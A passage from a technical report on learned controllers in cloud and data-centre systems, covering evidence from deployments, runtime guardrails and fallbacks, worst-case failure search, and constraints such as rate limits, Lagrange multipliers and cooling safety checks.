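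The trial also shows that such gains are hard to confirm, because stalls are rare and vary enormously between viewers. Yan and colleagues calculated that even with a year of viewing per controller, a 20% difference in stalling would be too small to detect reliably. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 10–15% or 12–25% from much shorter tests or recorded data. When Pensieve's developers tried a similar controller on Facebook's video traffic, the data rate rose by 1.6%.

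Published server autoscaler deployments are designed similarly to Fugu. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (2020) noted that no complete autoscaler based purely on reinforcement learning had yet appeared. The systems companies have reported since then mostly use learning to forecast, as Google's Autopilot and Meta's forecaster do.

*OptScaler* (Zou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that the payment company Alipay runs for over 100 applications. A learned model forecasts traffic, and a second model, continually corrected using live readings, estimates the CPU use that traffic will cause. An optimiser then plans the number of machines several steps ahead, keeping the chance of exceeding the CPU target below a set limit. The live corrections limit the damage when the relationship between traffic and CPU use changes.

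In one production cluster, OptScaler used 19.5% fewer machines than a fixed allocation of 190, which shows that it works on live traffic and saves money. But almost any competent autoscaler would save something compared with a fixed allocation, so the result is weak evidence that learning helps. In numerical tests against other autoscalers, OptScaler reduced SLO violations by over 36%.

Two systems at Alibaba provide further evidence from production. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reports that a predictive autoscaler called AHPA cut resource costs by more than 20% and that the other system improved resource use by 10–15%. He found larger gains from learning-based autoscalers only in test clusters and replays of recorded traffic. His review covers 1,794 papers, but he used a language model to classify them from their abstracts, so it gives only a rough picture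 of the field. Of the papers whose abstracts indicated how researchers tested the system, 15.8% used production data or a deployment.

There is less evidence on interference, which Khilji and colleagues left out. In *RAPID*, Penney, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller on a real server, where an important service competed with background work for memory and cache. They report nine times better service quality than earlier research controllers and 19–43% more background work. A one-second reading of P99 latency could be off by more than 100%, so RAPID learned to predict latency from the processor's own event counters, which respond faster. It settled on a stable policy within minutes, whereas earlier learned controllers needed hours. This result shows that a learned controller can work despite interference, but it comes from a test machine and a comparison with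 other research systems.

Alibaba also reports that its scheduler C-Koordinator predicts interference with over 90% accuracy and reduced latency by 17–36% in production. Balasubramanian does not explain how Alibaba built the predictor or which scheduler C-Koordinator replaced. The companies themselves published all of these deployment results, and they have little reason to report controllers they tried and abandoned.

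### Failures outside these tests

Khilji and colleagues used simulators that leave out contention for shared hardware, very short bursts and irregular delays inside the machines. They argue that a comparison between two controllers remains valid because both face the same simplified conditions. That holds for claims about the published benchmarks, but the ranking could change in production if contention harms one controller more than the other.

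None of these studies measured whether an overload could sustain itself. A self-sustaining overload seems impossible in RLScale-Bench, because the published formulas calculate CPU use and latency from the current traffic and number of copies of the service. No backlog carries over to the next step and no client resends a request, so the service recovers as soon as it has enough copies. The benchmark therefore would not show even a large difference in how a learned controller and a hand-written rule handle a retry storm.

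Detecting rare failures also takes many more runs. If a controller collapsed in 9.5% of runs, the chance of seeing no collapse in 30 runs would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. Thirty clean runs cannot rule out a collapse rate of nearly one in ten, which no operator would accept. Deliberately creating the dangerous conditions is more efficient. In the earlier retry example, researchers could lengthen the surge until each controller failed, then compare the surge lengths at which they failed.

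Effects on other services also received little attention. RLScale-Bench simulates a single service, and RAPID includes the background work in its goal. The closest comparison is Qiu's experiment with many controllers on one cluster, where learned controllers did better or worse than a hand-written autoscaler depending on how he trained them.

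## Monitoring a controller and replacing it when it fails

Tests before deployment can easily miss a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, so operators also need to detect failures while a learned controller runs. A guardrail checks a property of the running system and takes a predefined action when the property no longer holds. The action is often to switch to a fallback, a simpler controller that engineers already trust.

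### Six properties and four responses

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails for the learned parts of operating systems, such as those that decide what to keep in memory or which task runs next. The guardrails check six properties, which concern what the controller reads, what it decides, and how the whole system behaves.

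| What to watch | Property | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | They resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those in training |
| Outputs | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Slightly noisy network readings do not cause large changes in sending rate |
| Outputs | Decisions are legal | A memory allocation fits within the memory available |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A cache answers more requests than it would by discarding items at random |
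| Behaviour | The model is worth its cost | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| Behaviour | The system is fair and nothing starves | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

An input check can give a warning before harm occurs, but unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to bad decisions. In the RLScale-Bench tests, four of the six learned autoscalers had fewer violations than the Kubernetes rule on bursty traffic they had never trained on. An input check might have switched them off. Checking each input separately can also miss an unusual combination, such as low CPU use with a long queue.

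Output checks are fast and take little compute. A hard limit on actions can block illegal decisions, but it can miss bad decisions that are legal. Behaviour checks detect harm whatever its cause, though only after it has begun.

The proposal pairs these properties with four responses. The mildest is to log the violation for engineers to study, which suits early warnings such as a slow drift in the inputs. The second is to replace the model with a fallback. Many older operating-system rules need little history, so they can take over at once. The third is to retrain the model on newer data, but this takes time, and a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly. The last is to free resources by lowering the priority of some tasks or stopping them. Saxena and colleagues recommend this mainly when no fallback is practical.

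The paper tests one guardrail, on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a flash drive will be slow to answer a request. If it predicts a slow answer, the storage system sends the request to another drive that holds the same data. A "false submit" occurs when the model sends a request to a drive that turns out to be slow. The guardrail checked the false-submit rate every second and switched the model off when the rate exceeded 5%. Average latency then fell below that of LinnOS without the guardrail. The paper shows this only in a graph, without a percentage, and the experiment covers only one monitored property and one response to a violation. The published rule has no condition for switching the model back on.

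### Checks on data, model and outcome

In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier, more thoroughly tested framework, built at Microsoft for learned controllers on cloud servers. They counted 77 management programs on the company's servers and judged that 35% were of types that could benefit from learning on the server itself. A model trained this way learns from customers' live workloads, so engineers cannot fully test it in advance.

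SOL splits each controller into two loops. One collects data, updates the model and makes predictions, each with an expiry time. The other acts at regular intervals, whether or not a valid prediction has arrived. Developers must write three kinds of check:

- **Data.** SOL discards impossible readings before the model can learn from them.
- **Model.** SOL regularly assesses the model's accuracy. If it is too low, SOL withholds the predictions and uses a safe default, while the model keeps learning and may recover.
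- **Outcome.** A separate check looks for signs of harm to customers or the server. If it finds any, SOL takes a corrective action and stops the controller until the signs disappear.

The safe action depends on the resource. A controller that raises processor speed resets it to normal, and one that lends out idle cores returns them all. Developers also supply a clean-up command that lets operators stop a controller and restore the server without understanding how the controller works.

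Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into three learned controllers. The first uses reinforcement learning to set processor speed. The second is SmartHarvest, described earlier, which lends out idle cores. The third moves rarely used data to slower memory, with the goal of keeping at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory.

| Fault | Without the relevant checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
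| Speed: 5% of readings are impossible | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Speed: the model always picks the top speed, for a program limited by its disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Speed: predictions stop for 30 seconds | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Cores: the model learns from periods when customers used every core | P99 latency up to 40% higher | Well under 10% higher |
| Memory: access patterns keep changing | Objective met 66% of the time | 90% of the time |

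The fault with the cores is a case of selective observation, and it makes the model predict too little demand. SOL's version of SmartHarvest discards readings from periods when customers used every core.

The memory test shows why one check is not enough. The outcome check quickly corrected brief violations by moving the most-used data back to fast memory. But when the model stayed inaccurate for longer, the system took several minutes to meet its objective again with this check alone. The model check avoided that violation by withholding the bad predictions.

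These results come from one test server, and the researchers chose faults that their checks could detect. The results show that the checks work as intended, but not how often a production server would have a fault that no check covers.

Saxena and colleagues object that SOL checks each controller separately, so it can miss harm that several cause together. Two controllers that are each allowed to raise a customer's latency by up to 10% both pass if each raises it by 9%. If the effects multiply, the two together raise it by about 19%, and five such controllers would raise it by 54%. Qiu's twelve autoscalers each worked well alone but did far more damage than this when they ran together.

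The objection applies only partly to SOL. SmartHarvest's outcome check measures how long customers' programs wait for a core, including waits that other controllers cause. The check would detect the combined harm, but SmartHarvest can respond only by returning the cores it borrowed, even if another controller caused the waits. A system-wide guardrail has a similar problem, because a rise in total latency does not identify which controller to replace. The guardrail proposal lets checks combine measurements from across the operating system, but its experiment involved only one learned model.

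### A monitor for each failure

General latency checks detect that something is wrong but don't distinguish between causes that need different remedies. The table gives a more specific measurement for four of the failures, with values from the earlier examples.

| Failure | Measurement | Healthy value | Value during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Changes of direction in the number of copies | 2 a day, following daily traffic | 288 a day, for a ten-minute swing |
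| Self-sustaining overload | Original requests answered per message handled | 1 | 0.5, then about 0.33 |
| Distorted training data | Difference between districts in the records and on randomly chosen visits | None in either | Elevenfold in the records, none on random visits |
| Wrong signal | Larger model's advantage by the automated judge and by the answer key | The same | 15.9 and 28.9 points |

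Reversals in a controller's allocations are a better sign of oscillation than the total number of changes, because a controller that follows a steep rise in traffic also makes many changes. Bursty traffic can cause legitimate reversals, so the monitor should compare the controller's reversals with those in demand.

Useful work per message distinguishes a self-sustaining overload from an ordinary one. During the short surge in the retry example, the server was fully busy, but every message was an original request, so the ratio stayed at 1. The server must recognise repeats to calculate this ratio. Counting repeats as they arrive gives an earlier warning than counting them as the server handles them. For example, with a backlog of 140 messages and a capacity of 35 per step, the server takes four steps to reach a newly arrived repeat.

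A random sample can reveal distorted data because the controller does not choose what goes into it. SOL's memory controller, for example, scans some regions of memory less often to save work, but it scans a random 10% at the highest rate. If the model's scanning rates would have missed over 25% of the accesses in the sample, SOL stops relying on the model.

An independent measure of quality is the slowest of the four. In RouteNLP's pilot, experts found 2.6% of the router's answers unacceptable, against a baseline of 1.8%. They would need to grade about 5,300 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Such a check can guide retraining but is too slow to trigger a fallback within minutes. Another language model could grade the answers faster, but it would miss any mistakes it shares with the grader that produced the training labels.

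### Searching for failures before users meet them

Operators can also look for the conditions in which a particular controller fails. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki describe ReGuard, a 2026 system that does this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They applied it to Pensieve, the video controller from the streaming trial; Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

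Looking only for bad performance would mostly turn up networks so poor that no controller could do well. ReGuard instead searches for the largest regret, meaning the performance that a controller gives up compared with a good alternative under the same conditions:

R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e)

Here e is a sequence of network conditions, such as bandwidth at each moment, and J is the total reward. ReGuard trains a second learner to generate the sequence step by step, using the regret as its reward. For Sage and Park, the reference is whichever of three established hand-written rules does best on that sequence. For Pensieve, it is the best possible series of choices over a short stretch of video.

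On the sequences ReGuard found, Park did 43% worse than its reference on average, and Sage did 64% worse. The paper's headline range of 43–64% comes from these two results. Pensieve's gap from its reference was about 5,600 times as large as on ordinary recorded traffic, because its score can fall almost without limit when the video stalls.

Park failed when small jobs dominated the workload. It sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% on ordinary workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

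ReGuard compares the controller's choices with the reference's and turns recurring mistakes into short rules. One of Park's rules marks a state as risky if the new job is small, the slow server is busier than the least busy one, the fastest server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job, and the load is uneven. Further rules make the fast server available again. The controller acts as before in states the rules don't cover.

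The first set of rules reduced the gap by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park on conditions that weren't used to make the rules. The rules also reduced the small gaps on ordinary traffic. Retraining on difficult conditions, by contrast, increased Sage's gap on ordinary traffic up to about fifteenfold, so narrow corrections seem safer than changing the whole policy.

Hè and colleagues prove a bound on how close the search comes to the worst case:

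R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ

The term ε is how far the search falls short of the best result it could have found, and δ is how far the reference falls short of the best policy in the worst case. If the search finds a regret of 64 units, and ε is 5 and δ is 3, the true worst case is between 64 and 72 units. But the proof assumes a value for ε and gives no way to measure it, so in practice the search gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret but no upper bound.

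A weak reference can also hide a failure. If the controller and all three hand-written rules collapse under the same network condition, the measured regret is close to zero. The proof does not cover the added rules either, so they could do harm in untested states. After adding rules to Sage, the researchers searched again and found average gaps of 15%, then 4%. This is encouraging, but if the search method cannot find some kinds of failure, repeating it would not reveal them. All the experiments used simulated or emulated networks.

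### Leaving a trusted controller in charge during training

A fallback can be useful before the learned controller has made any live decisions. In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues measured how much damage a learned autoscaler does while it trains on a running service. In its first 100 training episodes, it had 56 times as many SLO violations as the hand-written Kubernetes autoscalers, which had five. In episodes 301–400, it still had ten times as many. Most violations occurred because it allocated too few resources. It also sometimes scaled up and down repeatedly.

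In AWARE, the Kubernetes autoscalers run the service at first, while the learned policy trains on records of their decisions. When the average reward reaches a threshold, the learned policy takes over and continues training on the live service. In tests on an 11-machine cluster with synthetic applications and recorded traffic, the initial phase reduced SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9 and raised average CPU utilisation by 47.5%, compared with the same learner without it.

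The records contain only the hand-written autoscalers' choices, so the learned policy could overestimate the value of actions missing from them. AWARE reduces this risk by steering offline training towards actions similar to those in the records. The policy may therefore start close to the hand-written autoscalers and improve on them only after it takes over.

The handover condition is less convincing. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at 130, roughly the reward that the hand-written autoscalers earn, and say the learned policy takes over once it matches them. They also report that with a higher threshold the hand-written autoscalers stayed in control forever, because the measured reward never reached it. This suggests that the reward measured the hand-written autoscalers' performance, in which case reaching 130 would not show that the learned policy was ready.

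After the handover, AWARE monitors the average and variability of the policy's reward. If either crosses its threshold, AWARE retrains the policy until both are back within the same thresholds. When the researchers made the thresholds too strict, the policy kept retraining and never settled into normal service.

### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

A switching rule can oscillate like any other controller. Suppose a guardrail switches to the fallback when more than 5% of requests miss the SLO, and back to the learned controller when fewer than 5% do. Under current traffic, 6% miss it with the learned controller and 2% with the fallback, because the fallback keeps more servers running. With this single threshold, the guardrail switches at every check.

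While the fallback is in charge, the figure measures the fallback's performance, not whether the learned controller has recovered. Requiring the figure to fall below 3% before returning doesn't solve this, because the fallback's 2% also meets that requirement. Deciding when to return requires measuring the learned controller while it is not in charge.

A learned controller that relies on predictions can keep making them while the fallback is in charge, without acting on them, as SOL's models do. Suppose the guardrail calculates the share of wrong predictions once a minute, whichever controller is in charge. It switches to the fallback (F) when the share exceeds 5% and returns to the learned controller (L) only after three readings in a row below 3%.

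| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions (%) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| One threshold at 5% | L | F | L | F | L | F | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Separate thresholds | L | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | L | L |

Using separate thresholds instead of a single one reduces the number of switches from six to two. However, the fallback then runs for nine minutes instead of three, which matters if it needs many more servers.

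Small samples can also cause false alarms. If a reading covers 400 predictions and the true error rate is a steady 4%, chance alone puts about one reading in eight above 5%. A single threshold would cause about 13 switches an hour. Separate thresholds would reduce this to about two every ten and a half hours, but the fallback would run about 99% of the time, even though the model is within its limit. Readings of 10,000 predictions would almost eliminate false alarms but take 25 times as long to collect.

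A policy trained by reinforcement learning may make no predictions that the guardrail can check, and nobody can observe the results of actions the policy did not take. One option is to return a small share of traffic to the policy and compare the outcomes with those for the rest of the traffic. The share should then grow in stages, because a good result on 1% of traffic may not hold at full scale, as with Mitzenmacher's aggressive routing rule.

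### When the monitor causes trouble

A monitor that can change what controls a system is part of the feedback loop, so it can fail in the same ways as a controller. For example, it may rely on the same faulty signal. SOL's processor-speed controller rewards a rise in instructions per second, and its model check uses a reward calculated from the same measurement. A program that repeatedly checks whether it can proceed executes many instructions without doing useful work. Running that program faster would probably count as an improvement for both the controller and the model check. The outcome check might also miss the waste, because it checks for idle or stalled processors and the processor running this program would be busy.

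Guardrails can also conflict. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so the system alternates between them. For instance, one guardrail might lower the priority of background work when users' requests are slow, and another might raise it again when the background work is starved of resources.

Switching to the fallback can be harmful, because the guardrail usually does it in unusual conditions, which the fallback may handle worse than the learned controller. In tests by Khilji and colleagues, the plain threshold controller cost far more than the learned autoscaler when readings were ten seconds old. A guardrail that responded to late readings by switching to the threshold controller would therefore have greatly increased the cost. Switching to the Kubernetes-style rule would have cost only slightly more than keeping the learned autoscaler.

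Even a good fallback may take effect too late. In the retry example, the service recovered if the controller restored the lost capacity after ten steps, but not after twelve. If a monitor needs eight steps to confirm a fault and the fallback needs four more to restore capacity, the overload continues even after the normal settings return. The response must then include turning some traffic away. Sometimes the automatic response prolongs the problem, and AWS's engineers had to switch off a failover for that reason in October 2025.

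Monitoring also uses resources. ReGuard's rules increased Pensieve's decision time from about 4% of the available time to 11–32%, which still left a comfortable margin. SOL's memory controller scans less often partly because each scan can slow customers' programs.

OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 shows how severely monitoring can disrupt the system it measures, although the outage involved ordinary monitoring software rather than a learned controller. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a new telemetry (automatic measurement) service overwhelmed the Kubernetes control plane, which manages the machines in a cluster. As a result, all the company's services were badly degraded or unavailable between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reports that OpenAI had introduced the service to improve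 reliability by collecting detailed measurements of the control plane, and that the outage began four minutes after deployment.

*OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the new service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and that the work per request grew with the size of the cluster. If that work was proportional to the number of machines, the total load grew with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines would then create 2,500 times as much load as a test cluster of 100, so a small test could easily look safe. Cached network addresses also kept services working for a while after the change, which delayed the signs of trouble.

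OpenAI's engineers quickly identified the cause, but the overload kept them from reaching the control plane to remove the telemetry service. According to DZone, they reduced the number of machines in each cluster, blocked other requests to the control plane and gave it more capacity. Under the same assumption about how load scales, halving the number of machines would have cut the telemetry load to a quarter. The engineers could switch off the telemetry service only after regaining access, so a monitor's off switch needs a route that the monitor cannot overload.

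## Limiting what a controller may do

A constraint is a limit on actions or outcomes that the controller must respect regardless of its objective. It works earlier than most guardrails, which act once a problem has begun. For example, a constraint can limit an action by requiring the controller to run at least ten copies, or limit an outcome by requiring it to keep slow requests below 1%.

Software can enforce a limit on actions exactly, because it can check each decision before carrying it out, but whether an outcome stays within its limit depends on how the system reacts. Khilji and colleagues point out that the rules for actions are known before anyone collects data. For example, a controller can't remove a copy when none is running, and a router's traffic shares must add up to 100%. An action's effect on latency depends on queues, shared hardware and other customers' behaviour, so a model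 of it has to come from data.

### Floors, ceilings and rate limits

Suppose an autoscaler has a floor of 10 copies, a ceiling of 60, and a rate limit that lets the number change by at most 10% per step. The service runs 40 copies, and a faulty reading makes the controller propose 5. The floor raises the proposal to 10, and the rate limit raises it further to 36. If the next reading is correct, the service will have lost four copies instead of 35.

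A rate limit bounds the size of a swing but does not remove its cause. In the earlier example, a controller with a gain of 0.8 and a lag of two steps turned an error of 10 into swings that reached −32 by step 15. If the same controller may correct by at most 2 per step, the error settles into a permanent swing between −3.6 and +3.6. The limit also slows the first correction, so the error takes six steps instead of three to fall to 2.

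After its October 2025 outage, AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. The same kind of limit would suit a learned controller.

AWS has not published the limit's value, so these numbers are illustrative. A service has 100 machines and needs 70, and faulty health checks mark 60 of them as broken. Without a limit, 40 machines remain and the service is overloaded. If the load balancer may remove only ten machines every ten minutes, engineers have half an hour before capacity runs short. But if the 60 machines really are broken, some are still receiving requests 40 minutes later.

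During the outage, engineers could only switch failover on or off, and load balancers had no failover for four and a half hours. A limit on failover would have preserved some of that protection.

### Replacing an illegal action

When a policy proposes an action outside its limits, the software can substitute the nearest legal one:

a′ = the legal action a with the smallest ‖a − proposed action‖²

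If a controller proposes a single number outside its limits, the nearest allowed value is the floor or ceiling. When numbers are linked, changing one can require changing the others. Suppose a router proposes to send 70%, 20% and 10% of requests to three servers, and no server may receive more than 50%. Cutting the first share to 50% would leave 20% of the requests without a server. The nearest allowed split is 50%, 30% and 20%.

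Replacing out-of-range proposals with the nearest allowed value during training can also produce a policy that keeps making such proposals. With a ceiling of 60 copies, proposals of 60, 80 and 200 all have the same result, so training does not favor 60 over the others. If an operator later raises the ceiling to 300, the policy may suddenly start 200 copies. A small penalty for proposals outside the limits reduces this risk.

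There is some evidence that correcting a controller's actions works better than penalising bad results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites work on cooling in which correcting actions led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward did, while still saving substantial power. The controller whose actions were corrected had also learned to imitate existing decisions before it started, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

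### How a ceiling can hide a fault

A ceiling limits the damage a faulty controller can do, as Sentry's maximum of 256 copies did. But once a controller reaches its ceiling, the number of copies no longer shows how many it would run without the limit. A count of 256 could mean that it would otherwise run 257 or 2,000.

Suppose a service has a ceiling of 60 copies and a CPU target of 50%, and a bug gradually increases its work until the service needs 75 copies to meet the target. The number of copies stays at 60 while CPU use rises to 62.5%, which may be too low to trigger an alarm. A 30% surge would normally raise CPU use to 65%, but now raises it to 81%, where delays grow quickly.

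As Wang and colleagues note in their Autothrottle work, CPU usage figures can hide a shortage too, because a service can't use more CPU than its allocation. Operators can catch both problems by recording what the controller requested and what it received, and raising an alarm if the two differ for long.

### Putting a price on violations

A limit on outcomes turns the controller's task into a constrained decision problem. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π, and C(π) its expected cost. Here "cost" means whatever the operator wants to limit, such as the share of requests that miss the SLO:

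maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

A common method puts a price, λ, on the cost and trains the policy to maximise J(π) − λ·C(π). This price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, changes after each step according to the measured cost c:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

With a limit of 1%, violations at 3% and η = 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2 in one step. It keeps rising until violations fall below the limit. The operator only has to choose the limit, and the update finds a suitable λ.

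This update is itself a feedback controller. Its signal is the violation rate, its action is the price, and its lag is the time the policy takes to respond to a new price. Suppose each unit of λ eventually lowers violations by two percentage points, so the right price is 1. If the policy takes four steps to respond, the price overshoots:

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
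| λ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Violations | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The price is already right at step 5, but violations are still at 2.6% because the policy is responding to an older price. The price therefore keeps rising and violations fall to 0.2%, so the operator is paying for more capacity than the limit requires. Then the price drops too far and violations exceed the limit again.

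The loop follows the same equation as the oscillating controllers described earlier, with a gain of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. With a lag of four steps, the loop settles only if the gain is below 0.35. Doubling η to 20 would raise the gain to 0.4 and make the swings grow.

Engineers can damp the loop with two extra terms:

λ = max(0, S + K_P·(c − d) + K_D·(c − previous c))

S is the running sum of η(c − d) from the plain update. The proportional term, with strength K_P, raises λ immediately when violations are high and falls to zero when they return to the limit. S starts to fall only after violations drop below the limit. With K_P = 15 and no derivative term, violations in the example fall below the limit at step 8 instead of step 10, and λ peaks at 1.30 instead of 1.40.

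The derivative term, with strength K_D, lowers λ while violations are falling, even if they are still above the limit. Adding K_D = 15 reduces λ at step 6 from 1.25 to 1.10. It doesn't lower the peak, which comes before violations start to fall. It also amplifies noise. If each reading covers 1,000 requests and the true violation rate is 1%, the measured rate typically changes by about 0.4 percentage points between readings by chance, which moves λ by about 0.07.

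### Why a limit on the average allows disasters

C(π) is an average, so it is 1% both for a service that misses its SLO on 1% of requests every day and for one that meets it perfectly for 99 days and fails completely on the hundredth. The multiplier λ may make the second case worse. If it updates once a day with η = 10, each perfect day lowers λ by 0.1, so a λ of 1 falls to zero within ten days and violations carry no penalty on the hundredth.

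*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) argues that cooling a data centre needs a stronger guarantee, because an unreliable policy can overheat equipment and stop critical services. The limit is meant to hold at every moment of every run, including early training, when a learner explores most. The paper uses an existing rule-based policy as its reference for safe behaviour.

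Setting d to zero does not provide this guarantee. The violation rate cannot be below zero, so λ could never fall, and each unavoidable failure would raise it permanently. A more practical option is to limit the average violation rate over the worst 5% of days. In the example, this average is 1% for the first service and 20% for the second. This approach still needs enough data to include the bad days.

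### Whether a controller should trade away its SLO

Khilji and colleagues argue that a service-level objective (SLO) is a condition the system must meet. They call it a "category error" to make the SLO one term of a reward and trade it against other terms, even if every measurement is accurate. They propose hard constraints drawn from operating contracts, or an explicit description of which spread of outcomes the operator prefers.

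If the reward counts a late answer as a loss of 1 cent and preventing it costs 1.1 cents, the controller lets the answer be late. Engineers often choose such weights by trial and error, so they may not have intended this trade-off.

When outcomes are uncertain, a controller may still accept some SLO misses to save resources, even if the penalty for each miss exceeds any possible saving. Autothrottle, for example, assigns a penalty of at most 1 to a minute that meets the SLO and at least 2 to one that misses it. Suppose one setting always meets the SLO at a penalty of 0.5, while another has a penalty of 0.3 in 95% of minutes but misses the SLO in the rest, at a penalty of 2.5. The second setting averages 0.41, so a learner that minimises the average prefers it. Autothrottle itself groups similar minutes and learns from the median penalty in each group to reduce noise. If a setting misses the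 SLO in 40% of a group's minutes, the median is still at most 1, so the learner treats the setting as one that meets the SLO.

The main objection to hard constraints is that a system cannot always satisfy them. Wang and colleagues ran a test application at 700 requests per second, close to the point where it would crash. Its SLO was 200 milliseconds, but P99 latency was 452 milliseconds under Autothrottle and 551 and 600 under two Kubernetes-style rules. If no available action can meet the SLO, a constraint that forbids every violation leaves the controller with no permitted action.

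Several limits can also conflict even though each looks achievable alone. Suppose a controller has three units left of each of two resources. Action A uses one unit of the first resource and four of the second, and action B uses four and one. If the controller checks each resource separately, both checks pass, because A stays within the first budget and B stays within the second, but neither action fits both. FSPO, Hu and colleagues' controller for training jobs, therefore checks whole sequences of actions against all its budgets together. In a test with 18 possible actions, this reduced the rate of wrongly approved actions from 19.7% to zero.

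When FSPO finds no acceptable action, it skips the interval and leaves the model unchanged. A training job can wait like this, but a live service keeps receiving requests.

The two positions are compatible in normal operation. An SLO that requires 99% of answers within 200 milliseconds already allows 1% to be late, and the controller can save money within that allowance. The argument for hard constraints is weaker when a service can't meet all its limits, because the constraints don't determine which limit to break first. Operators can set that order in advance. They might exceed the budget first, then turn away less important requests, and let latency rise only as a last resort. A similar rule is to serve original requests before repeats during a retry storm.

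### A learner that only sets targets

Dividing the work within a controller can also limit what the learner can do. Autothrottle's learner, for example, only sets targets for the hand-written controllers beside each service, which allocate the CPU time.

The target is a throttle ratio, the share of 100-millisecond periods in which a service uses up its CPU quota. Once a second, the local controller compares the measured ratio with three times the target. If the measurement is higher, it multiplies the quota by:

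1 + measured ratio − 3 × target

With a target of 0.1 and a measured ratio of 0.5, the controller raises a quota of four cores to 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 cores. When it does not raise the quota, it may cut it based on CPU use over the past five seconds. It skips cuts smaller than 10% and never removes more than half of the quota at once.

After each cut, the local controller checks throttling every 100 milliseconds for one second. If throttling is too high, it raises the quota to its old level plus the amount it cut. For example, if a cut from four cores to three causes too much throttling, the controller raises the quota to five, which helps clear any requests that have piled up.

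These local rules handle most short-term changes without the learner. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept the targets fixed while traffic varied between 150 and 450 requests per second, and P99 latency stayed within the SLO. The learner can still make unsafe choices, though. At the loosest target, 0.3, the local controller adds CPU only if the service exhausts its quota in more than 90% of periods, and users may already be waiting too long by then.

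In tests on three applications and four traffic patterns, Autothrottle met the SLO with up to 26% fewer cores than the best alternative for each application. The saving was at most 7% on the simplest application. The Kubernetes-style rules were fairly strong baselines because the researchers searched for the best CPU target for each application and traffic pattern.

A longer test replayed 21 days of traffic from a cloud provider, with the first day set aside for training and tuning. Over the remaining 480 hours, Autothrottle missed its hourly SLO 5 times (about 1%), compared with 71 times (about 15%) for the Kubernetes-style rule. It also used 12 fewer cores on average. In the five hours Autothrottle missed, traffic jumped between zero and about 400 requests per second.

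In every test with the same applications, Autothrottle used at least 41% fewer cores (rounded to the nearest percentage point) than Sinan, a system that uses neural networks to set CPU allocations directly. The comparison favours Autothrottle's structure, but the structure may not account for the whole saving, since the two systems also used different signals and Sinan could change allocations only in coarse steps.

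### Cooling data centres

Data-centre cooling is the best-known deployed case of a learned controller working under strict limits. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported the first results from a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built with the company's data-centre engineers. The system made recommendations, which human operators checked and carried out. The operators found this too much work and asked for automatic control.

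*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls data centre cooling automatically. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then chooses the actions predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints.

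The controller discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain. It also checks the chosen actions against a list of constraints the operators wrote. A local control system at the data centre then checks them again against its own list. This local check does not depend on the learned model, so it can still block a forbidden instruction if the model is wrong. Neither list can guarantee future temperatures, which also depend on how the building responds.

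The remaining safeguards are continuous monitoring, constant communication with the site, automatic failover to a neutral state, gradual handovers, hand-written rules as a fallback, and a human override.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, as training examples increased from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. They measured energy per unit of cooling against each site's past performance, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the improvement. They kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range later. Widening it carries some risk because the controller has collected little data outside its current limits.

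Accounts differ on what kind of learning Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may instead have used predictive control, which plans with a learned model of the system it controls. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller for fans and water flow in a large commercial data centre. The controller learned a linear model through random but safe exploration, then planned several steps ahead and revised the plan at each step. In this report, "learned controllers" includes both reinforcement learning and predictive control of this kind.

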